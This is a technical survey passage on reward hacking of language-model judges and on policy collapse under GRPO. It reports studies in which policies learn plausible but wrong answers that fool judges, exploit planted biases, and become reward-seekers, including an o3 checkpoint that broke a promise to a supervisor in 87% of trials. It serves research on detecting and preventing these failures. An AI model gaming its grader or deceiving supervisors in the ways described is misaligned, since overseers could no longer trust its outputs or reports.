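The setting also favoured hacking, since every prompt had a loophole and the model had practised using it. The theory assumes exact gradients, a fixed checker and no false negatives. If the checker rejects some correct answers, total correctness can fall even while hacks decline, because the rejected correct answers may disappear faster than the accepted ones increase.

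## Reward hacking of judge models

The classic measurements of reward hacking in language models come from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimised a policy against a small proxy of their "gold" reward model and recorded both models' scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. They measured that movement by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. The proxy's score kept rising with $d$, while the gold score rose and then fell along simple curves:

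$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Best of $n$ means sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest, without any training. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for instance, the gold score for best of $n$ peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. It falls to 0.75 at $d = 3$, which takes about 22,000 samples. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

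Gao's proxy reward models could only output a number, whereas a judge built on a modern language model can often solve the problem it is grading, so one might expect the judge to be much harder to fool.

### Self-play without an answer key

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and then judge its own answers without a reference solution. Each training round sampled four answers to each of 128 questions and paired accepted answers with rejected ones. The model was then trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the accepted answer relative to the rejected one. Like GRPO, DPO pushes the policy towards whatever the judge accepts. An exact-match check, hidden from both the policy and the judge, measured true accuracy on 1,319 test questions.

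Over two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. When Zhou rewarded exact matches instead, with the same algorithm and data, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen, so the judge's reward caused the inflated pass rate.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the policy's reasoning mode and requiring a short structured reply, so that the judge would have many wrong answers to mark. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 policies started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points.

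The policy's errors became more convincing during training. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers before training and 89% after. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the acceptance rate from its own frozen judge rose from 44% to 93%. The accepted errors were neatly laid out but contained wrong arithmetic. They were also shorter than before, so the policy was not simply padding its answers.

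Zhou then gave the same answers to judges not used in training. For one of the three training runs, the table shows each judge's false-positive rate and its $J$, the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

| Judge | False positives before | After | $J$ before | $J$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
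| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The strict ensemble still accepted 55% of wrong answers in this run, and 65% on average over three runs. Zhou attributes this to a blind spot that all the judges share, but the results only partly support that explanation. If the three judges had erred independently, they would all have accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training, close to the actual 55%. The ensemble fails mainly because every judge has become so lenient. Llama's fall in $J$ also overstates the transfer, since about half of it comes from Llama rejecting more correct answers. Still, of 255 answers that all three judges newly accepted, 117 replaced answers that all three had rejected.

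Training against the ensemble did not help. When the policy was rewarded for satisfying all three judges, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a separate 14-billion-parameter judge, not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou also proves more generally that if every judge responds to the same underlying plausibility, no voting rule in which an extra acceptance can only help an answer will screen out the most plausible errors.

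### Committing to an answer first

Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems on its own, but as a judge it accepted 91% of the wrong answers. Zhou attributes this to the judge being able to reach a verdict on a finished answer without solving the problem. It checks whether the steps look orderly and the result looks reasonable. The candidate answer also anchors the judge, pulling any calculation it does towards that answer.

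Zhou separated these effects with two prompts. The first told the judge to recompute the answer independently and reject if in doubt, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. The second required the judge to write down its own final answer before making any comparison, with the candidate still in view, and the false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. Hiding the candidate until the judge had solved the problem gave about the same false-positive rate, and this blind judge still accepted 97% of correct answers. Zhou calls a judge that commits to its own answer before comparing "de-anchored".

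Simple bounds describe both kinds of judge. With $p$ for the policy's accuracy and $a$ and $b$ for the judge's two error rates, as before, the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

$$a\,(1-p) - b\,p \;\le\; 1-p.$$

The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed one minus the accuracy, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. Zhou presents this bound as falsifiable, but it holds whatever the data. It is useful for showing how much room there is for hacking. At 21% accuracy the gap can reach 0.79, and the observed gap reached 0.735. At 84% accuracy it can't exceed 0.16.

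The bound for a de-anchored judge is more informative. If the judge chooses its answer independently and accepts only exact matches, it passes a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself. With $s$ for the judge's own accuracy on those problems,

$$a \le 1-s.$$

For $s = 0.93$, the limit is 0.07. The judge that Zhou told to recompute was at 0.719, about ten times the limit, so it can't have been solving the problems independently.

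When Zhou used the blind judge's verdict as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The policy's accuracy stayed flat, however, so these runs show that the reward resists hacking but not how well a policy learns from it. In a second experiment, training Gemma-3-12B on its own judgments inflated the pass rate in three of five runs and had no effect in the other two, which suggests that whether the policy finds the weakness in a short run depends on chance. When a blind Qwen judge provided the reward instead, none of the three runs showed reward hacking. The blind judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens in this experiment, while the anchored judge had only 256, so the extra computation may account for part of the difference.

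A judge that solves each problem before grading an answer is only as reliable as its own solution. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having judges choose the best of 16 candidate programs. Solving the problem first reduced the gap between the judge's acceptance and the real test results from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare, which an essay or a medical consultation doesn't have.

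### Planting a bias in the judge

For open-ended tasks the judge usually works from a rubric, and nobody knows the true quality of an answer, so it is hard to say when hacking starts or which bias is responsible. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting a bias of their own. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

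$$r = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b, \qquad b \in \{0,1\}.$$

A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the answer shows the planted feature, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. GRPO trains the policy on $r$, while the researchers track $J_{\text{clean}}$ separately. The clean score is only a reference point, because it still comes from a language model with its own biases.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The planted preferences were for certain words, a certain layout, warm good wishes, or answers that praise themselves. The policy hacked the reward in six of the eight combinations of prompt set and preference. The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which the bonus had clearly made $r$ diverge from $J_{\text{clean}}$ and the preferred feature had become common among high-scoring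 answers.

| Prompts | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Test score after training | Without planted bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Good wishes | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
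| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in successful ones. Within each set of prompts, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that GRPO reinforces a feature early if it happens to be more common in good answers, before the bonus has much effect. This pattern comes from only six runs and needs further testing. In the two combinations without hacking, they suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely to encounter the bonus. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since a bonus that no answer in the group receives doesn't affect the advantages.

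Once hacking began, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When prompted directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required layout in 66% of trials and each of the other features in at least 95%. Layout was also the only exploit that spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on the instruction-following test and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three hacked VerInstruct runs ended below their starting point, but on HealthBench only the self-praise run did. The other two still improved, though by less than they would have without the planted bias. They would therefore not count as hacking under Laidlaw and co-workers' stricter definition.

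Wang and colleagues also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads training logs without seeing the clean score or the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what shortcut the policy learned and searches for the step where the policy began using it. Its best version dated the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. General coding agents given the same logs were off by an average of 33 to 70 steps, and monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. The policy hacked the reward in all six runs, so the comparison does not measure how often a detector raises a false alarm.

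### Predicting which weakness a policy finds first

Real judges have weaknesses that nobody planted. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show that one can often predict which of these a policy will exploit first under GRPO. They studied 14 known kinds of degenerate answer, none of which contains any real mathematical work. Unlike Zhou's judges, theirs had a reference solution to compare each answer with, but several still accepted some of these kinds. The team measured six judges on the policy's ordinary answers and found them 93% to 99% accurate.

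GRPO can only reinforce a pattern that the policy sometimes produces and the judge sometimes accepts. The team therefore multiplies the two rates into a single number, the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,a.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in these runs), $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and $a$ is the judge's false-positive rate on those answers. A pattern that makes up 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time receives about three rewards per step. Measuring exposure before training takes a few thousand samples from the policy and a few hundred judge verdicts per pattern.

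The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that produced these patterns unprompted only 19 times in 174,760 answers. The team therefore taught it the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning, with each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these rates across three starting policies so that every pattern appeared once at every rate. They then trained with GRPO for 300 steps, without a KL penalty, in 36 main runs with seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

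Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, the pattern with the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the pattern the policy produced most often in 2. The probability of ranking an exploited pattern above an unexploited one was 0.974 using exposure, 0.937 using the false-positive rate alone, and 0.379 using the judge's general accuracy, where guessing would give 0.5. Because the accuracy figure is below 0.5, it indicates that less accurate judges were, if anything, safer. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was derived from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one.

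Fine-tuning had filled about a quarter of the examples with junk, so Lyu and colleagues added six runs with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners, and recorded their predictions beforehand. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs, and the onset fell within the predicted window each time. Onset time was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as if a pattern had to be rewarded a set number of times, a few hundred, before it took off.

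Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and GRPO's division by $\sigma$ helps explain this. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$. An exploit gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only accepted answer out of eight, but 0.77 if five of the eight are accepted. The average advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Under Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, the same acceptance rates would give a ratio of about 2.2, so switching to it would probably not remove the effect.

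Exposure predicts only the first exploit. A pattern becomes more common when the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group. Once one exploit fills the group, that average is the exploit's own acceptance rate, so a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can replace it, much as persuasive answers replaced correct ones in the three-answer example. This happened in three of the six two-pattern runs.

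In four further runs, the team repeated an earlier run with a rule blocking one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would dominate in three of the four. Blocking the pattern that had dominated the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before another pattern replaced it.

All this evidence comes from one small policy that was deliberately taught the exploits, and larger policies may find exploits that nobody has listed. Judges released in 2026 differ widely in their resistance to these crude patterns. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one of them on 85%. A judge that is immune to the crude patterns can still accept Zhou's plausible but wrong arithmetic, which is a different kind of error.

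### Learning to please the grader

Besides specific tricks, the policy might learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, which is taking unintended actions that score well, from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. A model that considers cheating on a programming test but decides against it because the grader would notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

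An accurate grader can't tell a reward-seeker from a model that simply does the task, because both give the same answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one coding style and users or developers prefer another. A second copy got the same preferences reversed. Setting the grader against someone else matters, because a model that knows only the grader's taste might assume that users share it. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses the style and $R_2$ how often the second does, the measure is

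$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means the model favours the grader. To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please one known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The method identified the right party in nearly all tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four test settings.

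They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader grew during training, while preferences between the other parties changed little. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed in the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty. With the roles reversed, it did so 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, $\Delta$ is about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.7 for the early one.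 The late checkpoint's rate before any documents was already close to 87%, so most of the effect came from the drop when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty.

Training a model to hack rewards strengthened its tendency to favour the grader. On one coding-style choice, the average shift in the grader's favour over three pairings with the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

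This result is awkward for reward calibration. Correcting the judge's scores stops the policy from gaining reward through a particular error, but a reward-seeking policy also earns full marks under a perfectly calibrated reward, so training does not discourage reward-seeking itself. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to cause trouble wherever the grader is absent or flawed.

It is uncertain how general the tendency is. Meinke, a co-author of the study, considers current models fairly consistently reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), a course project, tried to reproduce the effect on Ai2's *Olmo 3* but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model family with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatic checks. Its training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect. Højmark and colleagues expect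 the tendency to grow with continued training, because tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. The documents may also not have changed Olmo's beliefs strongly enough to affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues had the same difficulty in some of their test settings, where models rarely recalled the documents' content.

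## Policy collapse and its causes

A policy can collapse through reward hacking, but it can also collapse when the reward is accurate. Researchers use "collapse" for four different failures. The answers in a group may all earn the same reward, which leaves GRPO no signal to learn from. The policy may also lose variety in its outputs, settle on a useless behaviour that scores well, or lose some of its command of language because of the update itself. Improving the reward helps with only some of these failures.

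### Groups with identical rewards

When every answer in a group earns the same reward $c$, each advantage is $(c-c)/(0+\epsilon) = 0$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The policy does not get worse, but the computation spent on the group is wasted. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, define the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR) as the share of the $N$ groups in a training batch whose rewards have practically no spread:

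$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\,[\sigma_j < 10^{-6}].$$

When six Qwen2.5 models were trained on mathematics with groups of eight answers, an average of 28% to 45% of groups collapsed, meaning their answers were all wrong or all right. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 25% of groups were entirely wrong and 15% entirely right. Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, the collapse rate in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. Those three settings also affect accuracy directly, so the correlation does not show how much harm the collapsed groups did.

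AVSPO remedies a collapsed group by adding invented rewards before calculating the mean and standard deviation. Suppose 40% of groups have collapsed and one of them contains eight wrong answers. AVSPO adds six rewards, evenly spaced from 0.1 down to 0.017. The 14 rewards then have a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of about 0.034, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.73. In a group of eight correct answers, each would get +0.73.

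With AVSPO, the collapse rate fell to between 11% and 18%, a relative reduction of 58% to 63%, and average accuracy was about four to six points higher than with GRPO. The accuracy gain is better evidence than the lower collapse rate, because adding unequal rewards to a group necessarily gives it some spread. Even so, five of the six models scored lower on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, than before any training, so the benefit of AVSPO on that test was mostly that it lowered scores less than GRPO did.

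AVSPO also can't rank eight wrong answers by how close they came, since all eight get the same advantage. If the policy never solves a problem, the updates that make each wrong answer less likely cancel out on average. A judge can supply the missing ranking by giving partial credit, but a more accurate yes/no verdict would still score all eight answers the same.

An unreliable judge also lowers the collapse rate. If it accepts 20% of wrong answers, it will accept at least one in 83% of all-wrong groups of eight. GRPO then learns from reward differences that come only from the judge's mistakes, so a low collapse rate is a good sign only if the scorer is reliable.

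### Loss of variety

The entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, which falls to 0.06 if one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. Some decline in entropy is normal during training, since the policy becomes more confident about answers that work.

A perfect reward can still reduce variety more than a developer wants. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer with probability 0.4, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Both correct answers have an expected advantage of 0.5 under Dr. GRPO, but the policy samples the common one four times as often and so reinforces it four times as much. In a simple policy with one adjustable logit (the raw score that determines a probability) per answer, the expected changes are

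$$0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$$

for a learning rate of 1. The common answer goes from being 4 times as likely as the rare one to about 4.6 times as likely. Repeated updates widen the gap, although the reward rates the two answers equally. This is the concentration on initially likely solutions that Rad and colleagues found.

A more accurate judge does not prevent this loss of variety, so developers have to reward variety itself or change the policy update. In the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. For runs in which entropy collapses and later explodes, Verma recommends first checking entropy, the spread of rewards and answer length.

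### Degenerate behaviour that earns reward

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to make slide presentations using 14 tools. The reward combined six measures of quality, some from a judge model, with small bonuses and penalties for individual actions. Each successful tool call earned 0.01, and the slide-review tool succeeds even when there are no slides to review.

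After 200 training steps, the model completed 96% of its presentations. At step 300 it completed none, making two useful tool calls and then calling the review tool for the remaining 33 turns. By step 1,000 it called that tool on all 35 turns, produced no slides and collected a total reward of 0.35. Meanwhile, the average training reward had risen from about −0.95 to about −0.1, because calling the review tool could not incur the penalties for failed calls.

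A more accurate judge would not have removed the bonus for pointless reviews. The bonus was small, but each group contained only two answers, so whenever their rewards differed, GRPO gave one an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whether the gap was 0.01 or 0.5. The run also had no KL penalty, and clipping limited each update but not the total drift over hundreds of updates. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam blame the bonus, the group size and the missing penalty, though they did not test these separately.

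A KL penalty does not always prevent collapse. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used one with $\beta = 0.02$ while rewarding an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 yes/no legal questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a readable yes or no fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The trained model was right in 65.7% of the roughly 35 cases where it gave a readable answer, but that sample is too small to show whether it kept its legal ability.

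This reward did not depend on the answer. Longer responses earned more, up to about 308 words, but the software stopped every response at 256 tokens. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and average length rose from 136 tokens to about 250, so many responses probably hit the limit before reaching the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet distinguish this truncation from a learned tendency to avoid answering. The experiment used only one training run.

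The KL divergence gave little warning of the collapse. By step 45, accuracy on a smaller test set had fallen from 50% to 33%, while the logged divergence was only 0.007. A monitor based on citations, jargon and length also failed, because training had already increased all three.

A reward for correctness would address this failure only if it were large enough. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under the original reward, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a correct answer would need to earn about 2 extra points for the short response to compete.

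### Small rewards in groups that all fail

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, used a reward that was both accurate and small, and the policy still collapsed. Qwen3 agents performed household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and earned 10 points for completing a task. At each step they also predicted certain features of what they would see next. A program compared each prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The extra reward was the change in that score,

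$$r_t = \lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

Over an episode, the changes add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, which is never more than 0.1. That looks harmless beside a task reward of 10. But when every attempt in a group fails, the task reward is the same for all of them, and the prediction reward can supply most of the remaining differences. If $s_i$ is the prediction score before multiplication by $\lambda$, the advantage becomes approximately

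$$\hat A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

Here $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the prediction scores. The factor $\lambda$ cancels, as any rescaling does under GRPO. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 left the largest advantages at about 7 in either direction. (The software calculated the mean and standard deviation over as many as 200 steps at once, which makes such large values possible.)

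The agents learned to stay where the next observation was easy to predict. Wang names the result after the "dark room" problem, the puzzle of why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't sit in a dark room. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time and visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 21% and 4.6 for a healthy one. It solved no tasks, although it made fewer invalid moves.

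Removing the division by $\sigma$ from the start prevented the collapse. The 4-billion-parameter agent then succeeded on 51.6% of tasks, compared with 1.0% with the division and 49.5% under ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward. With neither the division nor the prediction reward, it reached 52.6%, so the prediction reward brought no measurable benefit. When Wang removed the division from a run that had already collapsed, success stayed at zero through all 11 later tests.

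In another run, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random rewards that had the same spread. Success fell to 23.4% but did not get stuck at zero. The complete collapse therefore seems to require a signal that the policy can learn to control.

Policy collapse is a risk when a judge grades failed attempts. Partial credit can provide a learning signal in groups whose rewards would otherwise be identical, but GRPO also magnifies small score differences that reflect style rather than progress. Rewards for individual reasoning steps carry a similar risk.

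### Collapse from the update rule

Search agents answer a question by alternating between reasoning and search queries. In a typical setup, a program checks only the final answer against a key, and GRPO gives every step of a failed attempt the same negative advantage. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 44% of the intermediate steps penalised in a Qwen2.5-7B run were probably correct. The paper counts a step as probably correct if all the documents it retrieved also appeared in successful attempts at the same question.

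That run collapsed at step 58 of 205. Its output degenerated into mixtures of letters and symbols, and eventually into repeated words. Wu and colleagues date a collapse from the point where the average reward, after earlier coming within 2% of its peak, drops below 80% of that peak and stays there for at least five steps.

They attribute the damage to an excess of negative advantages. A group's advantages sum to zero across answers, but not necessarily across tokens, since longer answers can carry more total weight. Lowering the probability of a fluent but wrong answer does not specify what should replace it, so some of that probability can go to nonsense. Positive advantages pull the policy back towards fluent text, but in this run they were too weak.

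Their method, CalibAdv, makes three changes. It moves a tag that opens every reasoning step into the prompt, so that right and wrong answers no longer push its probability in opposite directions. It also shrinks the penalty on an intermediate step according to $c_s$, the share of its retrieved documents that also appear in successful attempts:

$$\tilde A_s = A_s(1-c_s) \quad\text{when } A_s < 0.$$

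If two of a step's three documents are useful, its penalty shrinks from −0.77 to −0.26. Finally, CalibAdv scales the positive advantages on the final answer so that their total matches the negative total. The table shows the results of adding these changes one at a time. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the scores are averaged over seven tests. Outputs count as garbled if their perplexity is above 50, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing each token from more than 50 equally likely ones.

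| Training method | F1 | Garbled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 49.2 | run collapsed |
| Tag moved to prompt | 52.6 | 7.4% |
| Smaller penalties added | 56.3 | 6.7% |
| Rebalancing added | 56.7 | 0% |

Better scoring of the steps raised F1 by 3.6 points but barely reduced the garbled output. Rebalancing did the opposite. Scoring the steps with a judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, instead of by comparing documents changed F1 by only 0.04 points, but it needed three times as many processors and increased the time per training step from 809 to 1,351 seconds.

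Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trace collapse in similar agents to what they call lazy likelihood displacement. Training should make correct answers more probable, but their log-probability stays flat or falls. For a correct answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the warning sign is a change

$$\Delta = \log\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$$

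that is close to zero or negative.

In the run described in the most detail, the probability of correct answers first stagnated while rewards rose. From about step 60 to step 120, this probability declined slowly while rewards kept rising and gradients stayed stable. It then fell sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

Policy collapse occurs partly because right and wrong attempts are similar. By step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt. Penalising those attempts can therefore also lower the probability of the correct ones. The effect grows as the policy loses confidence, because unlikely tokens produce larger gradients. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$, which rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

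Deng and colleagues add a penalty that applies only when the probability of an action falls, and only to the tokens responsible for the fall. They report relative gains over GRPO of 45% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Wu and colleagues found that this penalty prevented collapse in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but did not produce a usable 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

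### When the trusted scorer causes the collapse

A strong model can write good answers and still be a poor scorer of another model's answers. The evidence comes from on-policy distillation, which is a different method from GRPO. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own answers, and a fixed teacher model scores every token. There is no comparison within a group. For token $y_t$ after preceding text $h_t$, the advantage is

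$$A_t = \log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid h_t) - \log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid h_t).$$

In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B to teach mathematics to a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. The table gives results on problems from three years of the AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Model | Accuracy | Reached length limit | Severe repetition |
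|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The teacher rarely wrote overlong answers and never repeated itself severely. Yet it gave higher advantages to the untrained student's overlong, repetitive answers than to its other answers, and training made them common. One plausible reason is that repetition is easy to predict once it starts. If the teacher gives the next repeated word a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.90, the word gets an advantage of about +0.10. If the teacher gives a sensible new step a probability of 0.30 and the student gives it 0.50, the step has an advantage of −0.51.

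In the run that collapsed, the training loss converged smoothly, as it did in a successful run with another teacher and student, where accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. Answers to the same problem became more alike in both runs, but much more sharply in the collapsed one. With the same teacher, excluding answers that hit the length limit from training reduced the degeneration and raised average accuracy by 3.1 points.

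### What a judge or oracle can address

The logs help identify the type of collapse, but entropy alone is unreliable. In one of Wang's healthy runs, entropy fell to 0.04 just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%, while in collapsed runs it recovered even though the success rate stayed at zero. Wang's alarm therefore also required near-perfect predictions and episodes close to the maximum length. It detected three new collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. In the search agents that Deng and colleagues studied, by contrast, entropy rose sharply before the collapse while response length barely changed.

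| Failure | Signals in the logs | What a judge or oracle can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rewards | No spread within groups, high ACR | Rank the answers, if its partial credit reflects real progress |
| Loss of variety | Falling entropy, similar answers | Little by scoring correctness more accurately |
| Degenerate behaviour that earns reward | Reward rises but independent test results fall; one action or maximum length dominates | Correct the cause, if it scores the real task and controls the final reward |
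| Damage from the update rule | Correct answers lose probability; perplexity and gradients rise | Reduce penalties on good steps, but the update also needs changing |

A judge or oracle is most useful against degenerate behaviour that earns reward. It can also help when every answer in a group gets the same reward, if it can rank partial attempts. Either way, it must score the policy's own answers reliably, including unusual ones. Developers can check this before training, since the bias of Cui and colleagues' teacher already showed in its scores for the untrained student's answers.

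## Turning judge scores into calibrated probabilities

Calibration in the narrow sense turns a judge's score into the probability that an answer is correct. To build such a reward, developers read a probability from the judge, correct for any bias from the order of the options, fit a calibration curve to labelled answers, and freeze the curve before training starts.

### Reading a probability from the judge

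The judge receives the problem, the policy's answer and a question such as "Is the final answer correct?" A program reads the probabilities that the judge assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word and ignores all other words:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

If "Yes" has probability 0.72 and "No" has 0.08, then $p$ is 0.90. Unlike a plain verdict, this number can differ between two accepted answers.

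Some developers use $p$ as the reward without fitting it to any labels. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) trained small models this way on mathematics problems that had no answer key. With a strong judge, the reward worked about as well as an answer key. The best results came from combining the two, with answer keys for the labelled problems and the judge for the rest. Models with under a billion parameters scored 5 to 10 points higher with this combination than with answer keys alone, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model scored about 1.5 points higher. A judge's probabilities can therefore be a useful reward without calibration, although Shen and colleagues also found that the answer-key rewards helped to stabilise the judge's rewards.

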